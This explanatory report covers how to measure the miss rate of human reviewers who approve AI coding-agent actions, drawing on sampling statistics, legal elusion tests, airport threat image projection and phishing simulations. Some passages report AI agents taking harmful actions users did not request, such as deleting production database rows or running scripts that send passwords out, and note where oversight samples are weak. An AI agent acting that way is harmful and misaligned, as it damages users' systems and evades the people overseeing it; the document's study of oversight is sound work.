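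For the company, a limit of 1% means that up to 100 of the 10,000 approvals could be bad. If its reviewers also rejected 40 bad actions, their detection rate could be anywhere from 29% (40 out of 140) to 100% (if they approved no bad actions). Finding no bad actions in a re-review of 300 approvals therefore shows that bad approvals are fairly rare, but it is very weak evidence of how good the reviewers are.

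The 40 rejections need checking too. If a second review shows that only 30 were bad actions and ten were false alarms, the lower limit falls to 30 out of 130, or 23%.

The 100 is an upper limit and shouldn't be treated as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be on the safe side can backfire when the limits are used in further calculations. For example, a company might retrain whichever team has the highest upper limit. A team with 30 clean re-reviews has a limit of 10%, and one with 300 has a limit of 1%, so the company would retrain the team it had examined least.

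Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian approach, which combines the sample with prior knowledge. That knowledge matters a lot when the sample contains no bad actions. For a sample of 300 with none, two standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge lead to estimates of about 33 and 17 bad approvals in the 10,000. If earlier re-reviews of similar work had found 2 bad actions in 4,000, pooling the results would give 2 in 4,300, or about 5 in 10,000. The pooled figure is probably the best of the three, as long as the agent and its tasks haven't changed much.

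### When the second reviewer misses things too

The calculation so far assumes that the second reviewer recognises every bad action. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm, and the same question applies to re-review. If the second reviewer catches only 60% of bad actions, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (300 × 0.6), or 1.67%. There could then be up to 167 bad approvals, and the first reviewers could have caught as few as 40 of 207 bad actions, or 19%.

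A company can estimate this catch rate by planting known errors among the items for re-review, or by having two people re-review the same actions without seeing each other's answers. The calculation for two people is called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

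Suppose two people re-review the same 1,000 approvals. Maria finds 12 bad actions and Tom finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Tom found half of the actions on Maria's list. If he also found half of all the bad actions, his 10 imply a total of 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Maria and Tom found 16 different bad actions between them, so about 4 of the estimated 20 escaped both. Maria found 6 of Tom's 10, so by the same reasoning she caught 60% of the bad actions. At the same rate, 10,000 approvals would include an estimated 200 bad ones. The numbers are small, so the total for the sample could plausibly be from 16 to about 25.

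The formula assumes that Maria is no more likely to find a bad action that Tom found than one he missed. In practice, some bad actions are harder than others for everyone to spot. Suppose the sample also contained 10 scripts with malicious code that neither of them recognised. The true total would be 30, but the formula would still give 20. Shared blind spots like this make the estimate too low, and two people with the same training probably have many of them. Pairing a database administrator with a security specialist might help, though their findings could then overlap so little that the estimate is too high.

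Wrongly flagged actions also inflate the estimate, because they add to the separate lists more than to the overlap. If Maria and Tom had each wrongly flagged two actions that the other had not, removing them would lower the estimate to 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13. Maria and Tom should therefore settle disputed findings before anyone does the calculation.

### Why rare harms are expensive to count

If one approval in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 300 will contain no bad actions 74% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a second reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 approvals and find no bad actions.

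Estimating the detection rate takes far more work. Dimm calculates that estimating the share of relevant documents a search found, to within 5 percentage points, takes a sample of about 400 relevant documents. Nobody knows in advance which documents are relevant, so finding 400 means reading about 400 divided by the prevalence, or 40,000 documents if 1% are relevant. In an approval queue where 0.1% of requests are bad, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 requests.

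A company can review fewer approvals if it sets a minimum detection rate and passes the team only when a sample contains no bad actions. By Dimm's formula, confirming a detection rate of at least 70% at this prevalence would take a sample of about 12,000 approvals. But even a team that catches 90% of bad actions would pass only about 29% of the time, because a sample that large would probably include at least one of its misses. The company also can't repeat the test until the team passes, since a bad team would eventually pass by chance.

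Dimm proposes testing in stages instead. To check for a detection rate of around 75%, the company would sample from all requests until it had 25 bad ones. The reviewers pass if they caught at least 24 and fail if they caught 14 or fewer. If they caught 15 to 23, the company continues sampling until it has 50 bad requests, then 100, 200 and 400 if the result is still unclear, with a narrower gap between passing and failing each time. This saves a lot of work when reviewers are very good or very bad. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, even the first stage would take about 25,000 requests.

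### Sampling more where the danger is

Stratified sampling reduces the number of second reviews needed by dividing the approvals into groups and examining a larger share of the risky ones. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 approvals were for high-risk actions, such as deleting data or changing production systems, and 10 of these were bad. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 high-risk approvals, and probably none of the 10 bad ones. If the company instead samples 200 high-risk approvals and 100 of the others, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and would find four on average.

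| | High-risk | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 500 | 9,500 |
| Re-reviewed | 200 | 100 |
| Found to be bad | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated total | 10 | 0 |
| Upper limit by the rule of three | – | 285 |

The company has to scale up each group separately. If it pooled the results, it would get 4 in 300, or 133 bad approvals in 10,000, because it examined so many more of the high-risk actions.

The company gets a good estimate for the high-risk group by learning less about the other 9,500 approvals, up to 285 of which could be bad. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome among those 9,500 is a badly formatted file. But the groups depend on someone's prior idea of what is dangerous, and a malicious script that runs under an ordinary-looking command would end up in the lower-risk group. The company should therefore still sample some approvals from that group.

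### The same test in lawsuits

Lawyers have used a form of re-review for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its files, sometimes millions of emails, and hand over the relevant ones. To check for misses, the searching side draws a random sample from the documents it set aside as irrelevant and counts the relevant ones. This is called an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

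According to a court order in the patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (Favro, 2023), Deal Genius examined 2,397 of the documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones. This elusion rate of 0.08% looked reassuring, but Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over the search, scaled it up to about 530 relevant documents among the 662,502 set aside. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

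Whether 530 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found. It would be a small loss next to 50,000 but a very large one next to 54, the number Deal Genius had handed over after its latest search. Similarly, a low rate of bad approvals doesn't mean reviewers catch most bad actions, because there may have been few to catch.

The other side then suggested a more specific search, which found 28 documents. All were relevant, and none had been in the random sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered a further search. But the sample contained only about 0.4% of the documents, so it had roughly an 11% chance of including any of the 28, and their absence doesn't mean the sampling was done badly. A well-chosen search can find rare items that a random sample would usually miss. A company could likewise search its approved commands for `git push --force`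 or for uploads to unfamiliar servers. That would find bad approvals with little effort, but it wouldn't show how many others there are.

An elusion test can also overstate how much a review caught if it samples from the wrong set of documents. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron, 2026) discusses a study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 people worked through a collection of 45,004 documents with software that learned from their decisions. The standard test sampled documents the software had set aside. None were relevant, so the review was estimated to have caught 100% of the relevant documents. When an expert examined 1,000 random documents from the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, the estimate was 64%. Human reviewers had seen the missed documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant, and the standard test did not sample from those.

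ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a hypothetical review of 5 million documents. Checking only a sample of the unread documents (an elusion sample) suggests that the review found 76% of the relevant ones. Also checking the reviewers' decisions lowers the estimate to 37%. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts in two recent American cases also refused to accept elusion samples alone.

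For AI agents, the equivalent mistake would be to re-review only the actions that ran automatically under saved rules, which tests the rules but not the human reviewers. Re-reviewing only the human approvals would miss any bad actions the rules allowed, so a company that wants to estimate how many bad actions its agents carried out has to sample both.

Second reviewers may also prefer to find nothing. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) studied barristers who sorted documents for an Irish lawsuit worth about $1 billion. It argues that people running an elusion test have an incentive to mark few documents as relevant, because each one lowers the search's score. For one vaguely defined category, two elusion tests estimated that the search had found 98% and 100% of the relevant documents,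 because the reviewers could justify calling nearly everything in the sample irrelevant.

Using outsiders didn't solve the problem. In another category, the original pair's test gave a score of 89%, while an independent pair's gave 15%. In a third, the independent pair's score was higher, at 93% against 67%. A company shouldn't let a team re-review its own approvals, but an outsider's verdict may differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

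### What counts as a bad action?

Re-review only measures misses if the second reviewer is right about which actions are bad. In the study by Harbison and colleagues, the barristers were experienced and each pair received the same briefing, yet pairs agreed on from 56% to 97% of the documents they both read. Lawyers who checked a sample of the barristers' work disagreed with them about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. So when a second reviewer objects to an approval, the first reviewer may or may not have missed a bad action.

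Second reviewers can also drift. One barrister marked 97% of a batch as relevant when two colleagues on the same task were down to 15% and 3%. Harbison and colleagues noticed such cases because each person also received 10% of their partner's documents. The same overlap would work for re-reviewers of agent actions, though it didn't stop the drift in the study.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most items are acceptable. Two reviewers who each reject a random 1% of actions will agree on 98% of them. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

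kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reports on three reviewers who classified 125 agent actions as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked. Their kappa was 0.52, usually called moderate agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

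However, these reviewers were a language model playing three characters, so the result doesn't show how much people disagree. The instructions to be cautious or pragmatic presumably created some of the disagreement. Turan also chose mostly difficult cases, and the question was partly whether an action needs approval at all. People could disagree about that while agreeing on whether to refuse the action. The experiment does illustrate how much a count of bad actions can depend on the reviewer's tolerance for risk. Of the cautious and pragmatic characters, one judged 38 of the 125 actions to be something other than safe, and the other judged 80.

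Disagreement over whether an action was bad matters most when the second review finds few bad actions. As Dimm points out, one borderline call can turn a clean sample into a failed one. A company can limit this effect by writing down its standard before the re-review starts and by reporting a range that reflects the disputed cases. If a sample of 300 approvals contains 2 clearly bad actions and 5 disputed ones, the estimate for 10,000 approvals runs from about 67 bad actions if none of the disputed ones count to about 233 if they all do.

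### Judging without hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. Radiologists face this problem when a woman develops breast cancer between two screenings and they look again at her earlier mammogram. A faint shadow is much easier to see for someone who knows where the tumour grew. A fairer test is to mix the old image with normal ones and give them to readers who don't know the outcome.

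A second reviewer who knows that a branch deletion destroyed a colleague's work will probably think the command was obviously dangerous. The company should therefore show second reviewers the request as it stood at the time of the decision, with the command, the user's instructions and the files the first reviewer could have opened. It needs to save all of these at that time, because a script may change before the second review.

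Later evidence can help establish what an action did. If an approved script turns out to have sent passwords to an outside server, the action was bad and approving it was a miss. The second reviewer should judge separately, from the saved request alone, whether the first reviewer could have known.

### AI models as second reviewers

A language model could re-review all 10,000 approvals at a much lower cost than a person could. In the Redgrave study, an AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, compared with 64% for the human team, but it also flagged more irrelevant ones. According to Cameron, using the tool took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team's review took 1,123 hours.

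Suppose a model flags 200 of the 10,000 approvals, and people confirm that 12 of those 200 are bad. The company still doesn't know how many bad approvals the model overlooked. If people also check 300 of the 9,800 approvals it didn't flag and find nothing, there could still be as many as 98 more by the rule of three. To get a tighter estimate without a larger sample, the company needs to know how often the model catches bad actions. If it catches 80%, the 12 confirmed misses imply a total of about 15. But a catch rate measured on one set of test cases may not apply to other kinds of harm, and if the reviewer and the agent are built on the same model, the reviewer probably fails to recognize some of the same problems as the agent.

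The model's explanations can also influence the people who check its work. The Redgrave researchers showed their expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked as irrelevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If the changes were right, his blind review had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. But as Cameron notes, nobody checked whether the AI's reasoning had corrected his mistakes or merely persuaded him, or whether it could also have led him to change correct decisions. As with automated code reviews, people should record their own judgment before they read the model's.

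### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic used a model in this way to compare manual approval with auto mode. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company.

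Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. If the grading is roughly right, the approval step failed to prevent serious harm in some real sessions.

However, the 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, not a miss rate, and flagged sessions are presumably much more likely than others to contain harm. Each session counts only once, even though it can include hundreds of approvals, and some of its actions may have run without a prompt under a rule the user had saved. The figure also leaves out the bad actions that users refused.

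The two modes are also hard to compare because users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. The safety systems may also have flagged different shares of sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how often people agreed with the model's grades.

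To estimate a miss rate, Anthropic would need to take a random sample of the requests that users decided by hand, from both flagged and unflagged sessions, and count the bad actions among the approvals and the refusals. Serious harm is probably so rare in ordinary sessions that the sample would have to be very large or oversample high-risk requests.

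## How does threat image projection work, and does it measure real detection?

Airports face an extreme version of the same problem, because bombs are so rare in baggage that searching a random sample of cleared bags would reveal almost nothing about how many bombs staff miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds fictional weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener, the person who inspects the images, notices them.

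### One test at the X-ray machine

Suppose a passenger's backpack goes through the X-ray machine. The software picks a pistol from a library of stored images, merges it into the image of the backpack at a random position and displays the result. The screener can't tell from the procedure that the pistol isn't really in the backpack.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe what happens next at a European airport. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the system records a hit, and the screener examines the image again without the pistol, because the backpack could also contain a real threat. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives. If the screener overlooks the pistol, the system shows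 a message about it and records a miss.

Airports typically run these tests on 1–4% of bags. Screeners know that TIP monitors them, but not which bags contain a test. The TIP hit rate is the share of test images that a screener detects.

### From radar screens to airport rules

The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and industrial inspectors more efficient.

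In 1990 the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security, including how it evaluated screeners. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned trials of TIP in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, on a machine that scans checked baggage for explosives. They treated whether TIP keeps screeners vigilant and whether it measures how well each one performs as separate questions. The two need different evidence, because TIP could measure performance accurately without improving it, or keep screeners alert even if their scores were too imprecise to compare.

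TIP is now mandatory in many countries. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if their TIP hit rate falls below a minimum, and must then pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

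### How many tests does a screener need?

A TIP hit rate depends partly on luck. One screener may get pistols lying flat in half-empty bags, while another gets bombs seen edge-on among cables. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that is real rather than due to luck.

The usual definition treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores (a measure of how widely they are spread) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Then:

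reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance comes from real differences between screeners and 30% from luck.

Nobody can observe the true scores, so Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each screener's tests in two. They had 1,199,838 tests of 728 screeners from four years of cabin baggage screening, with targets in 2.9% of bags. They paired each screener's consecutive tests, randomly put one test from each pair in each half, and calculated a hit rate for each half. If the hit rate reflects skill, screeners who do well on one half should also do well on the other. The correlation between the halves is the reliability of a hit rate based on as many tests as one half contains. They repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the results.

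More tests make the score more reliable because luck evens out. With k times as many tests, the variance of the true scores stays the same, while the variance of the errors shrinks to 1/k of what it was. This leads to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r₁ is the original reliability and r₂ the new one:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Suppose 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7. Setting r₂ to 0.8 and solving for k gives 1.71, so a reliability of 0.8 requires about 171 tests. For 0.9, k is 3.86, or about 386 tests. If 2.9% of bags contain a test, a screener has to inspect about 3,400 bags to complete 100 tests and about 13,300 to complete 386.

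The formula closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured. They conclude that about 100 tests per screener are enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate is below 90%. By the standards they cite, 0.7 is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups, but a score that has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, needs at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The number of tests needed for that higher reliability rose sharply over the four years.

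| | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests needed for 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| Tests needed for 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| Tests needed for 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |
| Screeners with too few tests for 0.8 | 25% | 82% | – |

Screeners completed an average of 345 tests per half-year, which would usually be enough for 0.8 but not 0.9. In the last half-year, nobody completed enough for 0.9. More screeners were working part-time in other areas or on machines the study left out, so they had fewer tests in the data.

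Suppose an airport requires a hit rate of 75%, and a screener's true rate is 80%. With 50 tests, the screener has a 19% chance of scoring below the minimum through bad luck. The chance is about 9% with 100 tests and 1% with 345. An airport that judged people on 50 tests would send many competent screeners for retraining.

### When the tests become too easy

The required number of tests doubled because the scores bunched together. The average hit rate rose above 90%, so good screeners could not score much higher than average. Measurement error also shrank, but the real differences between screeners shrank more.

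Screeners may have improved through training and experience, or they may have come to recognise the test images. The airport had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing about 250 objects from four angles. At 345 tests per half-year, a screener would complete 2,760 tests in four years and see each object about five times, or slightly less often because the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from familiarity. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

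Easy tests may also explain why an earlier study reached a more negative conclusion. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, examined seven months of data from 333 cabin baggage screeners, who had already worked with the same images for several weeks. Even with all seven months combined, the correlation between their hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33. Correlations between consecutive periods of one to three months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The researchers concluded that the data weren't reliable enough to assess individuals.

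These correlations understate the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only some of the tests. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 corrects for this, raising 0.33 to 0.50 and 0.58 to 0.73. The estimated reliability therefore ranges from poor to barely adequate, depending on how one splits the data. More data did help, since the correlation between odd and even days was only 0.19 for a single month. But Hofer and Schwaninger counted months rather than tests, so their result doesn't show how many tests a screener would need.

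They found much better reliability among 74 screeners of checked baggage, whose hit rates on odd and even days correlated at 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months. The images were harder, so the scores had more room to differ. These tests also used prepared images of whole bags, in which the same bomb always appeared in the same place. In cabin screening, the difficulty of a test also depends on which passenger's bag the software happens to choose.

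### Smuggling real objects through the checkpoint

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. If some screeners were good at noticing artificial-looking images but no better than others at finding real bombs, they would consistently score high on TIP. Checking TIP's validity, or whether it measures what it should, requires tests with real objects.

Airports run such tests covertly, with an auditor who poses as a passenger and tries to get a gun, knife or imitation bomb past security. Buser and colleagues compared the results with each screener's TIP hit rate in the half-year before and after. Their abstract reports 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners, but elsewhere the paper reports 1,194 tests and 468 screeners. They excluded objects that auditors hid on their bodies, because TIP doesn't test searches of people.

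Screeners detected the object in 79% of the covert tests. After adjustment for object type, test difficulty, checkpoint and machine, the odds of detection were 46% higher for each standard deviation increase in TIP hit rate (the text gives 48%). If an average screener finds 79% of objects, one whose TIP hit rate is a standard deviation above average would find about 85%, and one a standard deviation below would find about 72%. TIP therefore distinguishes better screeners from worse ones.

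The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. By the model's estimates, a screener with an average TIP hit rate would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests at one of the checkpoints, but only 35% of the most difficult. For a screener one standard deviation better at TIP, the 35% would rise to about 44%. Hindsight may exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because the quality control team reassessed each test's difficulty after discussing the result with the screeners. The team may have been more inclined to call a test difficult if someone had failed it.

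The TIP hit rates in this comparison also came from an average of 1,072 tests per screener. A hit rate from only 100 tests is more affected by chance, so it should predict covert results less well.

Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) mainly examined whether a short tablet test could predict how well American screeners perform at work. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff's team also compared TIP with covert tests and found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The 0.31 correlation would mean TIP accounts for about a tenth of the variance in covert test results.

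Weak correlations are only weak evidence against TIP if each person had few covert tests. Screeners at the European airport had an average of 2.5 each. Someone with two tests can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a perfect measure of skill would correlate only weakly with such scores. The larger study partly avoids this problem by modelling the result of each covert test instead of a score for each person.

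Airports shouldn't treat the TIP hit rate as the share of real threats that screeners detect. The average TIP hit rate was around 90% or higher in the later years, compared with 79% for covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a TIP hit rate of 90% will probably detect fewer than 90% of real threats, because real threats are harder to find on average. TIP is better for comparing screeners with each other, or the same screeners over time.

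A good score also applies only to the part of security where it was measured. In *Aviation Security* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the available test results were not, on their own, a comprehensive measure of an airport's or a screener's performance. At the time, the Transportation Security Administration used TIP on its passenger screening machines but not for checked baggage, so it had no TIP results on how well staff found bombs in checked bags.

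### Floating bombs and pistols in plain sight

The gap between TIP and covert test results raises the question of whether TIP images look real. In a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about what makes test images recognizable, then asked 51 others to rate 600 test images from their airport. The raters saw signs of artificial editing in 24% of the images. For example, some bombs appeared to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and others lay at an odd angle to everything around them.

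They also considered 26% of the images unrealistic because no terrorist would hide a threat that way, for example by placing a gun on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray, but 8% for threats in a bag or other luggage.

This could undermine TIP if screeners learned to look for editing mistakes instead of weapons. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test of how much the mistakes help, in which 83 other screeners viewed the same images in a simulation. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

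Easy hiding places had a much larger effect. Excluding bags with few or simple contents lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, so TIP seems to overestimate real detection mainly because it often puts weapons where they are easy to see. An approval queue with only obviously destructive test commands would overestimate scrutiny in the same way. The TIP estimates come from one airport and older X-ray machines that show each bag from a single angle. They also rest on a statistical model of how image features affect detection, not on an experiment that varied each feature separately.

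The simplest remedy is to place more test weapons in moderately cluttered luggage, though TIP should still sometimes use trays and simple bags so that screeners keep checking them. Airports can also prepare images of complete bags in advance and discard any that look wrong.

### Why projected weapons don't measure false alarms

A screener could get a perfect TIP hit rate by rejecting every bag. To rule this out, an airport also needs the screener's false-alarm rate, which projecting images of weapons into passengers' bags doesn't provide.

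When a screener rejects a bag without a test image, the system records what Hofer and Schwaninger call a non-TIP alarm. This is a false alarm if the bag was harmless, but the screener was right if it contained a real knife. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, many of these bags broke other rules, for instance by containing a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. The system also recorded only total numbers of rejected bags without test images.

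In the older study, non-TIP alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19% among cabin screeners. Some screeners with high rates may have been overcautious, and others may have screened more bags that contained prohibited items. An airport could separate false alarms from justified ones by recording what staff find when they search each rejected bag.

Whole-bag test images solve the problem more directly. The checked-baggage library in Hofer and Schwaninger's study combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags, and included every bag without its bomb. The system showed these images between those of real luggage. The airport knew which test bags were harmless, so it could count every rejection of one as a false alarm. This works for checked baggage because the screeners usually sit away from the passengers and can't see that a bag on the screen doesn't exist, while a cabin screener next to the conveyor belt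 would notice.

With both rates, an airport can calculate how well a screener tells dangerous bags from harmless ones. The formula for d' in the first section assumes that the impressions of harmless and bad items follow bell curves of equal width. In X-ray screening, they don't seem to. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites studies suggesting that the curve for harmless bags is only about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for bags with a threat. She recommends a measure called dₐ, which allows for this difference. With s as the ratio of the widths, h as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate:

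dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(h) − s × z(f))

Suppose a screener detects 85% of threats and rejects 15% of harmless bags in the morning, but detects 67% and rejects 2% in the afternoon. d' rises from 2.1 to 2.5, which wrongly suggests that the screener got better at telling the bags apart. With s = 0.6, dₐ is about 2.0 both times. The screener's ability hasn't changed, but by afternoon they require more evidence before rejecting a bag. The hit rate alone would show that more threats were getting through, but not why.

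### Does TIP help screeners find real threats?

The main argument for TIP improving detection is that people tend to miss rare targets, and TIP should counter this by making threats less rare. TIP also tells screeners whether they were right, which may motivate them. Cormier and Fobes expected TIP to work as training too, since people tend to retain skills better when they spread practice over time. They thought tests at irregular intervals would be much more effective than tests at fixed ones.

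But in the laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the low miss rate occurred when half of the images contained a target. A test rate of 2.9% is far lower, so the benefit may be much smaller. The benefit also depends on whether practice with fictional threats makes people better at finding real ones. If the library contains mostly familiar pistols and bombs, screeners may get better at finding those but not at recognising a new kind of device.

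Other laboratory research is somewhat encouraging. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes an experiment in which 108 people trained for half an hour and then watched for threats in views of a building's interior. One researcher suggested that simulated threats would make real ones seem less rare and easier to notice. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that people respond faster when targets are rare, but miss far fewer of them if they can correct their answers. Some misses may therefore come from responding too quickly, and a chance to reconsider might prevent them without planted tests.

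Evidence from screeners at work is harder to interpret. In a four-month field study in Buser's thesis, screeners inspected images for up to an hour at a time, and their hit rate fell over the session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. This suggests that screeners can stay alert for longer than the 20 minutes that EU rules allow, but it doesn't show whether they would have been less alert without TIP. The rising hit rates in the four-year study don't show this either, since they could reflect training, better recruitment or familiarity with the images.

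TIP might even make screeners less careful when they report a suspicious object and the system displays a message that there was no test, because they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP, so that screeners also expect threats that the computer didn't create.

An airport could measure the benefit of TIP by randomly assigning checkpoints or weeks to different rates of TIP and comparing how often screeners find real objects in covert tests. Reliably detecting an improvement from 79% to 84% would take about 940 covert tests at each rate, even if the tests were independent. The four-year study had only about 1,200 tests to analyse. Detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points would take about 210 tests at each rate.

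## What have simulated phishing campaigns shown about testing staff covertly?

Employers also run covert tests on people whose main job isn't security. Phishing is fraudulent email that tricks the recipient into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In a simulated phishing campaign, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations and records who clicks the link, who then enters a password and who reports the email. Those who fail usually see a page that explains their mistake, a practice known as embedded training. Staff generally know that the tests happen, but not when.

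### Eight months of tests at a health system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, and a click counted as a failure. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in four other groups saw training that was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

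On average, the failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The most successful email, about a change to the vacation policy, had a failure rate of roughly 31% in both. These averages include people who never saw any training because they had never clicked, so the effect on those who did see it may have been larger.

Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed interactive training had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who had received it but not completed it, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because people who completed static training did no better than those who didn't complete it. But completing the interactive training required answering every question, so it may have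 selected more strongly for careful people.

The employees also had to take a security course every year, but how recently they had taken it made no significant difference to their failure rate.

### When training seems to backfire

An earlier experiment had an even worse result for training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the half without training.

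The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it "made me feel safe". However, only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) also found signs of harm in the records of 17 campaigns at an American university from 2016 to 2020. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next simulated email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The effect almost disappeared when the page appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious emails. But each campaign had its own email and its own page, so it's hard to tell which made the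 difference.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that people took before the simulated email rather than after failing. Among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, neither lectures nor lectures with interactive exercises significantly changed how many people clicked or reported. But the control group had only 462 people. At a click rate of 10%, its margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of the size Ho and colleagues found. In an earlier poster about the same kind of experiment, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), the researchers reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, but the full study did not confirm that gain.

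Reminders may matter more than what the training teaches. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 4,554 employees of a Swiss company received three simulated phishing emails within six weeks. After a failure, some saw a training page, and others got an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Among people who had failed at least once and still had a test to come, 7.9% of the control group entered their details all three times, compared with 0.7% of those with the training page and 1.5% of those with the warning email. These percentages correspond to only about ten, one and two people, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. But the warning email also reduced repeated clicking, which the training page did not do significantly.

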